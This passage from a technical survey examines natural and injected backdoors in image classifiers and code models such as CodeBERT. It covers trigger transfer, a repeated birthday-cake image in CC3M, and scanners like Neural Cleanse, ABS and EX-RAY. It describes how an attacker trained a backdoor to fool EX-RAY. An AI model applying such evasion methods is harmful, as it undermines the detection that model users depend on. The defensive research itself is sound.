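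Tao and colleagues suggest that training with smaller batches leads a model to rely on somewhat different low-level features, which would fit the first case. Their results are therefore no reason to choose a small batch size as a defence.

An old trigger that still works is more informative than one that fails, because it proves that the retrained model has a natural backdoor. The experiment supports the conclusion that ordinary changes to the training settings don't remove the weakness. More drastic changes can reduce it, such as retraining on pictures that already carry triggers, but these methods change both the pictures and the training procedure, so they don't separate the effects of the two either.

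### Data and architecture in code models

Chen and colleagues made a more direct comparison in their study of code models. They fine-tuned three existing models, CodeBERT, CodeT5 and UniXcoder, by training them further for a particular task. The triggers were made-up names for variables or functions.

In one test, all three models were fine-tuned on the same data. The team built a trigger on two of them and tried it on the third. In another test, the team built a trigger on a model fine-tuned on Python code, then tried it on a model with the same architecture fine-tuned on Java code. The triggers generally lost some of their effect in both tests, but they worked better between models that shared a dataset than between models that shared an architecture.

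This fits the view that data matters more, but the comparison was uneven. Only the shared-dataset triggers came from a search on two models, which favours triggers that generalise. The change of data was also large, since Python and Java are different languages. Many of the effects are small. In code summarisation, even the best trigger produced the target word in only 22.43% of summaries on the model the team built it for.

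Chen and colleagues then looked for the cause in the data. For each token (a word or part of a word that the model handles as one unit), they calculated the share of its occurrences that came with the target label, and flagged tokens whose share was more than three standard deviations above the average. Every trigger they checked contained at least one flagged token.

One trigger, "align_FN_loads_sam_filename", was meant to raise a piece of code in the search results for queries containing the word "file". With this trigger, the code ranked on average 30.99% of the way down the list. The token "filename" is 6.5 standard deviations above the average, and removing it moved the code down to 40.86%. Removing unflagged tokens generally had little effect.

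Removing a suspected cause is a stronger test than trying a trigger on another model, but the team removed the token only from the trigger, not from the training data. This shows which part of the trigger the model responds to, but not how the model came to respond to it. The five most extreme flagged tokens, used by themselves, also did little better than random ones, so a statistical link in the data is not enough to make a good trigger.

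The word "bias" is also misleading for some of these tokens. A variable called "filename" is a reasonable clue that code deals with files. Like the cat features in the vision transformer's trigger, it is real evidence for the target, but the model gives it too much weight.

The team also varied seven fine-tuning settings for CodeBERT, and the ASR stayed at around 40%. They conclude that the learning procedure has minimal impact. But as in the ResNet18 experiment, they reused old triggers. Every run also started from the same pretrained model, so the experiment did not vary the pretraining, which produced most of what the model had learned.

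### A birthday cake in web data

A single picture that appears hundreds of times in web data can be a more direct cause. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, report what they call an unintentional backdoor in CC3M, a public collection of about three million captioned web pictures. They could still download 2.3 million of the pictures.

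The team trained a CLIP model on these pictures, computed its representation of each one, and ranked the pictures by how isolated their representations were compared with those of their neighbours, since planted triggers tend to stand out in this way. Among the top-ranked pictures, they noticed several that looked alike and had the same caption, "the birthday cake with candles in the form of number icon". Such pictures appear 798 times, about 0.03% of the dataset.

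That share is larger than an attacker would need to plant a backdoor in a CLIP model. Earlier work did so by poisoning 0.01% of the data, which is 230 pictures in a set of 2.3 million. Ordinary classifiers generally require 1% to 10%. The team trained for 30 epochs, so the model processed cake pictures with that caption about 24,000 times in total.

To test whether the cake works as a trigger, Huang and colleagues adapted *Neural Cleanse* to search for a mask and a pattern that would bring the representation of any picture close to that of the cake caption. On ImageNet test pictures, the resulting trigger had an ASR of 92.38% on their own model. A second search, on a model released by the open-source project OpenCLIP, found a trigger with an ASR of 98.92%.

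This could be an ordinary targeted universal perturbation, which might exist for any caption. To check for this, the team ran the same search twice with "a photo of great white shark" as a control target, and got attack success rates of 45.37% and 13.09%.

The control is weaker than it looks, because the searches had different starting points. The shark searches began with a random pattern, while the cake search began with a picture of a birthday cake and a mask covering the whole image, so it started from something the model would already match to the caption. A fair control would start the shark search from a photograph of a shark. Huang and colleagues also don't report the size of the final triggers. If a trigger covers most of the picture with cake, a person might well call the result a cake too, and the trigger would not meet the usual conditions for a backdoor.

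The link between CC3M and the OpenCLIP model is also uncertain. Huang and colleagues say the backdoor in CC3M passed into that model, but they also say the model was trained on CC12M, a separate and larger collection. They count the cake pictures only in CC3M. If CC12M contains few of them, the 98.92% needs another explanation.

Deleting the 798 pictures, retraining the model and running the search again could settle whether the repeated pictures are the cause. Huang and colleagues did much the same for planted triggers. When they removed the 10% of pictures that looked most suspicious and retrained, the ASR of a planted patch fell from 100% to 0%. Each training run takes roughly 100 hours on one high-end graphics card, so the test on the cake would be feasible.

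If the cake result holds up, its mechanism is closer to data poisoning than to whatever makes blue patches work as triggers on CIFAR-10. The repeated pictures link one visual pattern to one caption, as an attacker's copies would, although the caption is accurate and apparently nobody intended harm. Someone can list the pictures responsible, and deleting them should remove the trigger.

Deleting a short list of pictures is unlikely to remove natural triggers that come from curated datasets such as CIFAR-10, because the features behind them are probably spread thinly over thousands of different pictures with correct labels. Reese and colleagues study weakness to patches separately from shortcuts that a model learned from its dataset, and the two may well have different causes.

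Tao and colleagues propose training on more diverse data, for instance by adding a much larger unlabelled set. The cake example is a reason to doubt this remedy, because large web collections contain repeated pictures that nobody has checked. The ImageNet results also cast doubt on it, since ImageNet's training set has about 1.28 million pictures, 25 times as many as CIFAR-10's, yet nearly all the universal patches in the survey's ImageNet models had an ASR above 80%.

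### An experiment that would separate the causes

To separate the causes, researchers would have to vary the data, the architecture and the training independently, then run a new search for backdoors on each model. The smallest such experiment would use two sets of photographs of the same classes from different sources, two architectures (such as a ResNet and a vision transformer) and two training recipes, giving eight combinations. Researchers would need to train several models for each combination, with different random starting weights, to measure how much the results vary by chance.

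It would be better to compare models by the smallest trigger that reaches a fixed ASR, such as 80%, on new pictures after the same amount of searching. Most transfer tests instead report the ASR of an old trigger, and the survey reports the best ASR within a generous size limit. If models trained on one dataset needed a trigger of about 40 pixels and models trained on the other needed 120, whatever their architecture and recipe, the data would be the main cause of the difference. If the gap appeared between ResNets and transformers instead, the architecture would be the main cause.

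Researchers could also edit the data. If blue triggers work because pictures of the target class contain more blue, those triggers should fail on a model retrained on pictures with equal amounts of blue in every class. Researchers could then search for new triggers to see whether the model had become safer. If they found a green trigger of the same size, the data would have determined the trigger's colour, but the weakness itself would have some other cause.

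## Do natural backdoors show that classifiers overfit to low-level features?

Natural backdoors show that classifiers respond too strongly to certain patterns. But there is little sign that this is overfitting in the usual sense, and some of the patterns are not low-level. Tao and colleagues suspect that different models trained on the same dataset "learn or overfit on similar low-level spurious features". Low-level features are simple properties such as colour, texture and fine detail, rather than the shape of an object or its parts.

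On this account, a trigger works by supplying a feature in concentrated form. Suppose in a typical picture of a ship, the ship's shape adds 4 to the logit for "ship" and the texture of the water adds 0.5. A patch with ten times the usual amount of that texture would add 5, more than the ship's shape does.

Whether a model has overfitted and whether the feature it uses is low-level are separate questions. A model could overfit to the shape of one particular ship, or make sensible use of colour to recognise a lemon.

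### Three meanings of "overfit"

In the textbook sense, a model overfits when it memorises its training pictures, including their accidental details, and so does worse on new pictures. In a looser sense, a model overfits when it learns patterns that hold throughout one dataset but not elsewhere. For example, if every ship photograph in a collection came from a camera that added a blue tint, the tint would predict "ship" in the collection's test set too, but not in anyone else's photographs. Tao and colleagues' use of the word "spurious" suggests they mean the looser sense.

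People also use "overfit" to describe a model that relies on patterns that predict the class well everywhere but that humans don't use. This is misleading, since the model has learned something true about the classes.

Natural triggers work on thousands of new pictures and often on other models. Both facts count against memorisation, but neither is conclusive. The poisoned models in *BadNets* learned their triggers from particular training pictures and still responded to them on new ones. Models with overlapping training sets could also memorise some of the same pictures. Better evidence comes from research on ordinary adversarial examples.

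### Features that predict well but break easily

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that many adversarial examples exploit patterns that really do predict the class. They define a feature as any function f that turns a picture x into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. With two classes, labelled y = −1 and y = +1, a feature is useful if

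average of y · f(x) ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

and robustly useful if it stays useful after the worst change δ that an attacker is allowed to make:

average of [lowest value of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A non-robust feature is useful but not robustly useful. For example, suppose a texture feature and a shape feature both have an average y · f(x) of 0.5. If an attacker can shift the texture feature by 0.8 and the shape feature by only 0.1, the texture's average falls to −0.3 and the shape's to 0.4. Only the texture feature is non-robust, because its negative average means it now tends to point to the wrong class.

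Whether a feature is robust depends on which changes to the image are allowed. Ilyas and colleagues allow only small changes across the whole image, so a feature that is robust in their sense may still fail against a patch.

To test whether non-robust features predict the class, the team built training sets that look mislabelled. For each training picture, they chose a target class and added a small perturbation that made an ordinary model classify the picture as that class. They labelled the result with the target class, trained a new model on these pictures alone, and tested it on the original, correctly labelled test set.

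One version used targets chosen at random. Another used a fixed rule, such as labelling every dog "frog". The fixed rule is a harder test, because a model that learned from the visible shapes would misclassify every dog in the test set as a frog.

| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a subset of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed towards a random class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
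| Perturbed towards a class set by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) and got 62.0% with random targets and 33.4% with a fixed rule. The fixed-rule result is about ten points lower than the original, but still far above the 10% expected from guessing.

Memorisation cannot explain these results, because patterns memorised from particular training pictures would not help a new model classify different pictures correctly. But CIFAR-10's test pictures come from the same collection as its training pictures, so a quirk of the whole collection, like the blue tint, would pass this test as easily as a pattern that holds everywhere.

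### Removing the features from the data

If fragile features in the data cause the weakness, removing them should make a model safer. Ilyas and colleagues tested this with a model already trained to resist small perturbations. For each training picture, they started from an unrelated picture and adjusted its pixels until the resistant model's second-to-last layer gave nearly the same output for both. The new picture should contain only the features the resistant model uses. A second model, trained on these new pictures in the ordinary way, was much more robust than a model trained that way on the original pictures.

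When Crawford and colleagues repeated this on CIFAR-10, the gain was limited to small perturbations. Against pixel changes of up to 3 on the 0-to-255 scale, the model trained on filtered pictures classified 42.2% of pictures correctly, compared with 3.7% for an ordinary model. With changes of up to 8, its accuracy fell to 2.0%, while a model trained on adversarial examples reached 61.6%.

Crawford and colleagues found that the model trained on filtered pictures went back to using non-robust features. They argue that a dataset's features depend partly on how a model processes the pictures. This fits the finding that a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer trained on the same dataset can have quite different triggers.

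### Flaws in a single model

An adversarial example may also have nothing to do with features of the data. Crawford and colleagues use the term "adversarial bugs" for perturbations that exploit a blind spot in one particular set of weights. To find them, they train four more models in the same way with different random starting weights and average the models' class probabilities. They then calculate

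score = D(original, perturbed) / average D between clean pictures of the two classes

where D is the Jensen–Shannon distance, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. A score near 1 means that the perturbation changes the other models' answers about as much as replacing the picture with a real one of the target class. A score near 0 means that they hardly respond, so the perturbation exploits a bug in the original model.

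For an ordinary ResNet50 trained on CIFAR-10, 39.6% of successful perturbations scored below 0.1 when the limit was 3 on the 0-to-255 scale. The share fell to 14.5% at a limit of 5 and 0.2% at 8. Bugs therefore seem to matter mainly for very faint changes, and most natural triggers are much stronger.

Crawford and colleagues also repeated the mislabelling experiment with perturbations designed not to work on other models. The new models' accuracy was 11.3% with random targets and 7.8% with the fixed rule, so they learned almost nothing about the real classes from these perturbations.

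Bugs were also fragile. A random mixture of flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes returned 85.7% of the pictures with these perturbations to their original class, compared with 4.5% of those with ordinary perturbations. Many of the *Neural Cleanse* triggers that stopped working after a 2-degree rotation may be partly bugs, but natural triggers that work on several architectures are unlikely to be.

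### Universal perturbations as features

Each perturbation in these experiments was tailored to one picture, whereas a natural trigger has to work on many. Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, studied this difference in a VGG19 model trained on ImageNet. They recorded the model's logits for a picture alone, a perturbation alone, and the two added together. They then measured the Pearson correlation between the combined logits and each of the other two, which is 1 for a perfect linear match and 0 for none.

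They checked the method by adding together 1,000 pairs of ordinary pictures. In 445 pairs, the model gave the sum the same label as one of the two pictures, and that picture had the higher correlation 96% of the time.

When Zhang and colleagues added moderate random noise to a picture, the classifier's logits still had a correlation of 0.91 with those for the picture alone. When they added a universal perturbation aimed at "sea lion", that correlation was close to zero, and the logits correlated with those for the perturbation alone. They conclude that a universal perturbation contains features of its own and that the picture acts as noise. By contrast, perturbations tailored to one picture had little effect by themselves.

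If the picture is only background noise, almost any set of pictures should work for computing targeted universal perturbations. A test supported this. The team used unrelated pictures in place of the model's training data, and the resulting perturbations worked about as well as those from methods that had the original data.

This explains how one patch can override thousands of different pictures, but it does not show whether the model was right to learn the feature. A planted yellow square would probably dominate the logits in the same way, although yellow squares do not predict any class in clean data. Zhang and colleagues' method measures how strongly a pattern affects the model, not how well it predicts the class.

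In *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, Park, Wei and colleagues (2021) tested how well universal perturbations predict labels by repeating the mislabelling experiment with them. They used a ResNet-18 and ten broad classes built from ImageNet, such as birds, trucks and fungi. Training on tailored perturbations gave 74.5% accuracy on ordinary test pictures, compared with only 23.2% for universal ones. On CIFAR-10 the figures were 64.3% and 23.3%.

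Universal perturbations contain a little information that predicts the class, since accuracy is above the 10% that guessing would give. But a ResNet-18 with random features, in which only the final layer is trained, exceeds 30%. Accuracy also fell as the team computed each perturbation from more images, from 74.5% with one image to 34.3% with 16 and 19.1% with 256.

These results are more relevant to natural backdoors than the 63.3% from Ilyas and colleagues, because a universal trigger must also work on many pictures. They suggest that triggers may exploit patterns that strongly affect the model but only weakly predict the class. Such patterns would be closer to what Tao and colleagues mean by spurious features.

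But the accuracy could instead be low because universal perturbations for the same class tend to look alike. If every picture labelled "bird" contains the same faint bird's head, a new model may learn to detect that head and fail to recognise birds in other poses. Park and colleagues found that using more perturbations per class helped only slightly, but the extra perturbations also looked similar, so this result does not rule out the explanation.

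### Texture bias

Research on texture seemed to give the low-level account broader support. In a 2019 study, Geirhos and colleagues made images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as the outline of a boat with the texture of a chair. Convolutional networks trained on ImageNet tended to classify these images by texture, while people tended to classify them by shape. If classifiers mostly use texture, it would be unsurprising that a textured patch can mislead them.

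Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute this interpretation. They point out that the "texture" in these pictures also contained colours and pieces of outline, and filled the background as well as the object. The people in the study answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have encouraged them to choose by shape.

Their own experiment removed one kind of feature at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. It used 800 ImageNet pictures from 16 everyday categories and 20 human participants, who saw each picture for a fifth of a second. The team cut each picture into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffled the squares to disrupt overall shape, and did the same with a 6-by-6 grid to disrupt local shape. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps edges, and removed colour by converting the pictures to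 greyscale.

The table gives accuracy as a share of the accuracy on the unaltered pictures.

| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| Vision transformer | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
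| CLIP vision transformer | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

Disrupting local shape did by far the most damage, so Burgert and colleagues conclude that the networks rely mainly on local shape rather than texture. Their method has weaknesses too. In a separate check with almost the same settings, the smoothing filter left about half of the texture by the team's measure. Shuffling also creates artificial edges between squares, and these alone could confuse a model. Finally, the team mostly chose pictures that a ResNet50 had classified most confidently, so the results may not hold for harder pictures.

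Even if Burgert and colleagues are right, a low-level feature can still make a good trigger. Their experiment measures what a model needs to classify ordinary pictures, but a trigger only has to be enough to change the model's answer. In the ship example, removing the water's texture would lower the total of 4.5 by only 0.5, so the model would seem to depend almost entirely on shape. A patch with ten times the texture could still mislead it. Their work does undermine the argument that triggers must be low-level because convolutional networks use little else.

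Burgert and colleagues found that models with the same architecture depended more on colour for medical images and more on texture for aerial and satellite images. This suggests a way to test the low-level account in other fields. If triggers exploit the features that a model normally uses, colour triggers should be smaller for the medical models and texture triggers smaller for the aerial and satellite models.

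### A trigger made of high frequencies

The trigger that Tao and colleagues found using the Fourier transform, with its average ASR of 89.40% on clean CIFAR-10 models, is probably the best example of a low-level trigger. For a picture with M rows and N columns, the transform is

h(u, v) = Σ_r Σ_c x(r, c) · exp(−2πi(ru/M + cv/N))

where x(r, c) is the pixel value in row r and column c, and h(u, v) gives the strength of one wave. The highest frequencies are alternations between neighbouring pixels. For example, a row of four pixels with the values 10, 10, 10 and 10 has a strength of 40 at frequency zero and nothing elsewhere. The row 12, 8, 12, 8 also has 40 at frequency zero, but adds 8 at the highest frequency. The two rows have the same average brightness and would look much the same to a person.

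Tao and colleagues allowed only a small change to the strengths of an image's frequencies and searched for a universal trigger that would make models classify images as automobiles (class 1). In the example they show, most of the change is in the high frequencies. A person would not mistake the resulting raindrops or ripples for part of a car, so the models seem to respond to fine detail that has no obvious connection to cars.

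The result covers only one target class, and some classes may be easier targets than others. CIFAR-10 pictures are also only 32 pixels wide, so an animal's leg or the edge of a wheel may be two or three pixels across. In pictures this small, high frequencies carry information about shape as well as texture. Repeating the search with only low frequencies allowed would show whether the high ones are necessary.

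### Triggers that look like objects

Low-level features alone do not explain other triggers. In one natural composite trigger, the added half-picture looks like part of an aeroplane. After Tao and colleagues retrained a model to resist small patches, composite triggers still had an ASR of 100% on it, and they accept that this type may not depend on low-level features. But a model that responds to half an aeroplane is hardly making a mistake, so composite triggers are weak evidence about small patches.

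Smaller triggers can also resemble objects, as with the antler-like pattern for "deer" and the vision transformer's cat-like trigger.

Park and colleagues studied this resemblance in universal perturbations, which people can partly recognise when the contrast is increased. They saw dog and cat heads, birds, insects, and the outlines of cars. To find out whether the model responds to these parts, they cut 64 random 80-by-80-pixel squares from each perturbation and tested each one alone. The squares with the highest ASR also looked most like the target class.

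The perturbations also kept some of their effect when the team shifted them horizontally or vertically, but perturbations tailored to one picture did no better than chance after a shift of more than eight pixels.

An adversarially trained model, however, did not respond to the universal perturbations, even at several times their original strength. Park and colleagues conclude that a faint bird's head can be a non-robust feature even though a person can recognise it. Non-robust features are therefore not always low-level, so the experiments by Ilyas and colleagues cannot by themselves show that natural triggers are low-level.

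More plausibly, triggers range from fine ripples to recognisable parts of objects. The search finds whichever pattern raises the target class's logit most within the size limit, and that pattern varies with the model, the type of trigger and the class.

### Measurements that would decide

Researchers could test whether the patterns in natural triggers predict the class by repeating the mislabelling experiment with these triggers. They would search a clean CIFAR-10 model for many different triggers for each class, paste them onto training pictures of random classes, and label each picture with its trigger's target. They would then train a new model on these pictures and test it on pictures without triggers, both from CIFAR-10 and from a separate dataset with the same ten classes.

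| Accuracy on CIFAR-10 test pictures | Accuracy on the separate collection | What the triggers probably exploit |
|---|---|---|
| About 10% | About 10% | Memorised details or flaws in one model |
| Well above 10% | About 10% | Quirks of CIFAR-10 |
| Well above 10% | Well above 10% | Patterns that predict the class generally |

An accuracy of about 10% on both would be hard to interpret, because the new model might learn to recognise the patches, whatever they contain. The triggers would have to vary in position, colour and content to make this less likely. The score that Crawford and colleagues use could then separate memorised details from flaws in one model, since models trained on the same pictures may share the details but not the flaws.

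Researchers could test whether a trigger is low-level by applying Burgert and colleagues' method to the trigger instead of the whole picture. They would shuffle small tiles of the patch, smooth it, or remove its colour, and measure the ASR after each change. If a shuffled patch still worked, the model would be responding to colour or texture. If the patch failed when shuffled but still worked without colour, the arrangement of its parts would matter more.

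Optimised patches are fragile, so a low ASR after shuffling might only reflect that fragility. The search should therefore include small random distortions from the start, and shuffling should be compared with other changes that alter the pixels by the same amount.

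## Can a scanner tell a natural backdoor from an injected one?

Scanners can tell many natural backdoors from injected ones by examining which features a trigger uses or how easily a search finds it. Early scanners relied on the trigger's size, which does not distinguish the two. The newer methods work against common attacks but can fail when the attacker's trigger resembles an ordinary feature of the target class.

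Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021) explain in *EX-RAY* that the difference matters because a false alarm puts blame on a developer who did nothing wrong and may lead a user to throw away a good model. In their view, nobody should use a model with an injected backdoor, because somebody tampered with it, but people can use one with natural backdoors if they take precautions.

### The outlier test

*Neural Cleanse* inverts a trigger for every class and flags any class whose trigger is unusually small compared with those of the model's other classes. It compares classes within a model because normal trigger size varies between models.

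The scanner first finds the median trigger size and how far each class's trigger size is from it. The median of these distances is the median absolute deviation, which a single extreme value hardly affects. The scanner multiplies this deviation by 1.4826, which makes it equal to the standard deviation if the sizes are normally distributed. A class's score is its distance divided by the scaled deviation. If the score is above 2 and the trigger is smaller than the median, the scanner reports the class as an attacker's target.

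Suppose a clean model has ten classes, with trigger sizes of 20, 40, 42, 45, 47, 50, 52, 55, 58 and 60 pixels. The median is 48.5, and the distances from it are 28.5, 8.5, 6.5, 3.5, 1.5, 1.5, 3.5, 6.5, 9.5 and 11.5. The median distance is 6.5. The scaled deviation is 6.5 × 1.4826, or about 9.6, so the smallest class scores 28.5/9.6, or about 3.0. The scanner flags the clean model as tampered with because one class happened to be easier to reach than the others. If the smallest trigger had 30 pixels, its score would be 1.9 and the model would pass, even if an attacker had planted that trigger.

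Some false alarms would occur even if no class stood out. In a normal distribution, about 2.3% of values lie more than two standard deviations below the mean. If the sizes vary independently, the chance that at least one of ten classes falls that low is about 21%. Among the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, about 23 would fall that low.

Real trigger sizes also overlap. Liu and colleagues list the trigger sizes for all 90 pairs of classes in two CIFAR-10 models. One model is clean, and they poisoned the other so that a trigger would move class 1 to class 0. The smallest natural trigger in the clean model has size 24, and the trigger for the poisoned pair has size 21. The outlier test normally uses one size per class, but when applied to each set of 90 sizes, it gives the natural trigger a score of 1.9 and the injected one 1.8. Both scores are below the cut-off, and the natural trigger looks slightly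 more suspicious.

The poisoned model has another trigger of size 21, which moves class 8 to class 0, although nobody poisoned that pair. Triggers into class 0 average 31 in size in this model and 62 in the clean one. Poisoning one pair may therefore have made class 0 easier to reach from every other class, and it is unclear whether the resulting triggers should count as natural or injected.

### False alarms in the TrojAI competition

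The TrojAI programme ran a competition in which teams had to tell poisoned models from clean ones. The round 2 training set had 552 of each. The models sort artificial traffic signs, placed on street photographs, into 5 to 25 classes. About half of the poisoned models respond to a polygon pasted on the sign and the rest to a photographic filter. When Liu and colleagues searched for polygon triggers, *Neural Cleanse* flagged 332 of the 552 clean models, or 60%, and ABS flagged 218, or 39%.

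One cause was that some classes are nearly identical. In clean model 123, two classes are blue octagons that differ only in a small symbol at the centre. ABS found a small trigger that made the model classify the first sign as the second, and the trigger looked like the second sign's symbol. Liu and colleagues call this a natural backdoor. It may not be one under Tao and colleagues' definition, because a person who saw the second sign's symbol on a blue octagon might well call it the second sign.

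The size limit on the search was another cause. The planted polygons covered between 85 and 3,200 pixels, so a scanner with a low limit would miss the larger ones. But large triggers are easy to find in clean models too. With the limit at 3,200 pixels, ABS flagged more than 400 of the 552 clean models.

In round 4, the organisers also gave scanners only 2 to 5 clean pictures, compared with 10 to 20 in earlier rounds. A search can easily find a pattern that works on so few pictures but fails on others. Such a pattern causes a false alarm without being a natural backdoor, so the share of clean models that a scanner flags can overstate the share that have one.

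### How EX-RAY compares features

Liu and colleagues designed EX-RAY to check the triggers that another scanner finds. They published a later version at CVPR 2022 as *Complex Backdoor Detection by Symmetric Feature Differencing*. The method assumes that a natural trigger works by supplying features that normally distinguish the target class from the victim class, while an injected trigger uses something foreign to both.

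One example of a natural trigger is a 25-by-25-pixel patch that made a clean ImageNet model classify 78% of hummingbird pictures as juncos, another kind of bird. The patch contains what look like a junco's eyes and beak.

EX-RAY works at a layer near the end of the network, where the model describes a picture with a set of feature maps. Each map records where one learned feature appears. Let g(x) be the feature maps for picture x, and let h be the rest of the network, which turns them into a class. EX-RAY looks for a mask M, with a number between 0 and 1 for each map, that satisfies two conditions for pictures x_V of the victim class V and x_T of the target class T:

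h(g(x_V)·(1 − M) + g(x_T)·M) = T

h(g(x_T)·(1 − M) + g(x_V)·M) = V

Swapping the feature maps that the mask selects must also swap the model's predictions. Swapping every map always works, so the search starts with a mask of ones and shrinks it, with a heavy penalty if the swap fails in either direction. The resulting mask, M₁, selects approximately the smallest set of features that separates the two classes.

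EX-RAY then repeats the search with the victim pictures and the same pictures with the trigger. This gives a second mask, M₂, for the features that the trigger uses. It classifies the trigger as natural if the masks overlap enough:

Σ min(M₁, M₂) > β × min(Σ M₁, Σ M₂)

where β is 0.8 by default. For example, suppose a layer has five maps and M₁ is (1, 0, 1, 0.5, 0), which adds up to 2.5. If M₂ is (0.9, 0.2, 1, 0.3, 0), its sum is 2.4 and the overlap is 0.9 + 1 + 0.3 = 2.2. That is 92% of the smaller sum, so the trigger counts as natural. If M₂ is (0, 1, 0.2, 0, 1), the overlap is only 0.2 out of 2.2, or 9%, and the trigger counts as injected.

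Two searches can find different masks by chance, so EX-RAY has a second test. It uses M₁ to swap maps between the pictures with and without the trigger, and M₂ to swap maps between the two classes. If more than 80% of the predictions change as intended in every case, EX-RAY classifies the trigger as natural despite the masks' small overlap. If all the triggers found in a model are natural, it reports the model as clean.

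The swap has to work in both directions because a trigger can add features of the target class or suppress features of the victim class. A mask that only had to move V to T could miss triggers that suppress features. On the polygon models in round 2, this one-sided version detected 157 poisoned models and the full method detected 198. Both raised 19 false alarms.

A simpler test measures how close the activations for pictures with the trigger are to those for pictures of the target class. It gives the wrong answer for the two models that Liu and colleagues use as examples. The distance was 0.59 for a planted trigger and 0.74 for the natural trigger in model 123, although the natural trigger should have been closer to its target class. Most activations are unrelated to the difference between the two classes, and they obscure the few that are related.

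### Results on TrojAI and ImageNet

The table shows how many models ABS flagged by itself and how many remained after EX-RAY checked its triggers.

| Models | Poisoned, ABS alone | Poisoned, with EX-RAY | Clean, ABS alone | Clean, with EX-RAY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 2, polygons | 254 of 276 | 198 | 218 of 552 | 19 |
| Round 2, filters | 260 of 276 | 204 | 293 of 552 | 32 |
| Round 3, polygons | 235 of 252 | 200 | 208 of 504 | 46 |
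| Round 3, filters | 213 of 252 | 149 | 334 of 504 | 39 |
| Round 4, polygons | 137 of 143 | 105 | 355 of 504 | 53 |
| Round 4, filters | 331 of 361 | 242 | 376 of 504 | 46 |
| ImageNet, patches | 7 of 7 | 7 | 7 of 17 | 0 |

Across these results, Liu and colleagues report that EX-RAY removed 78% to 100% of ABS's false alarms, missed 0% to 30% more backdoors, and raised accuracy by 17 to 41 percentage points. The best figures, 100% and 0%, come from the 24 ImageNet models. On the TrojAI models, EX-RAY removed 78% to 91% of the false alarms and lost 15% to 30% of the correct detections.

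The gain in accuracy looks large partly because the starting point was so low. For round 4 polygons, adding EX-RAY to ABS raised accuracy from 44% to 86%. But 504 of those 647 models are clean, so a program that called every model clean would have scored 78%, eight points below EX-RAY and far above ABS alone with these settings. Liu and colleagues had set high size limits so that ABS would miss few poisoned models and EX-RAY would have many false alarms to remove.

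They also compared settings on the same models, which could make the table too favourable. The competition's hidden test sets provide a fairer check, because the organisers ran each program on their own server. They measured the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a scanner gives a randomly chosen poisoned model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Adding EX-RAY to ABS raised it from 0.74 to 0.89 in round 2, from 0.82 to 0.90 in round 3 and from 0.55 to 0.90 in round 4. At the time, the combination ranked first in rounds 2 and 4 and second in round 3.

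EX-RAY also cut *Neural Cleanse*'s false alarms from 332 to 73, though correct detections fell from 180 to 127. It made less difference to a scanner from another team, SRI, which had trained a classifier on 800 labelled models from the same round. That scanner flagged only 17 of 158 clean models without EX-RAY and 9 with it. Examples of the attack therefore seem to help a scanner a great deal, but someone checking a downloaded model doesn't usually have any.

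When few models are poisoned, even a low false-alarm rate can make most alarms false. On round 2 polygons, ABS with EX-RAY flagged 3.4% of clean models and 72% of poisoned ones. At these rates, if one model in 100 were poisoned, a scan of 10,000 models would correctly flag about 72 and wrongly flag about 340. About one alarm in six would be correct, compared with about one in 43 for ABS alone.

EX-RAY also makes it more practical to look for large triggers. To find planted composite triggers in CIFAR-10 models, Liu and colleagues let ABS change up to 600 of the picture's 1,024 pixels. ABS then flagged all 20 clean models as well as the five poisoned ones. EX-RAY reduced the false alarms to four and kept all five correct detections. For reflection triggers, it reduced the false alarms from 17 to three and again kept all five correct detections.

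### When the comparison fails

EX-RAY assumes that natural triggers use the features that separate the classes and that injected triggers do not. It should fail when either half of this assumption is wrong, and Liu and colleagues found an example of each case.

In the first case, a clean model had two classes so alike that even their central symbols looked similar. A small, arbitrary disturbance was enough to move an image from one class to the other. The trigger resembled neither symbol, so EX-RAY classified it as injected. Many natural triggers in ordinary photo classifiers, such as the noise-like ones Tao and colleagues found in a ResNet-50, may cause the same problem. However, a pattern that looks random to a person could still activate the right features in the model.

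In the second example, the victim and target signs differed mainly in border color, which was red or white. The planted trigger happened to be a red polygon, and EX-RAY classified it as natural.

An attacker can create such an overlap on purpose. Liu and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 model with a backdoor triggered by an 8-by-8 patch, and added a second loss that penalised differences between the activations for patched pictures and those for real pictures of the target class. They then used EX-RAY to try to distinguish this model from 20 clean ones. When the second loss had little weight, EX-RAY caught the poisoned model with no false alarms. At a weight of 100, it also flagged 20% of the clean models, and at 1,000 it flagged 65%.

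The model's ordinary accuracy was 89% at the lowest weight and 87% at a weight of 100, so an attacker can make detection less reliable with little loss of accuracy. Accuracy fell to 82% at a weight of 1,000, a drop that a buyer might notice, and to 10% at 10,000, which is no better than guessing. The test used only one poisoned model at each weight, too few to give a reliable rate.

### Smoothing the model

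Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020), in *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken*, take a different approach, which finds working triggers in poisoned models but not in clean ones. It starts by smoothing the classifier. The smoothed version adds random noise to a picture many times, cleans each copy with a denoising network, and returns the class that the original model chooses most often:

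g(x) = the class c with the highest probability that f(D(x + δ)) = c

where f is the original model, D is the denoiser and δ is the noise. Faint patterns tend to disappear in the noise, so changing the smoothed model's answer takes a stronger and more visible change.

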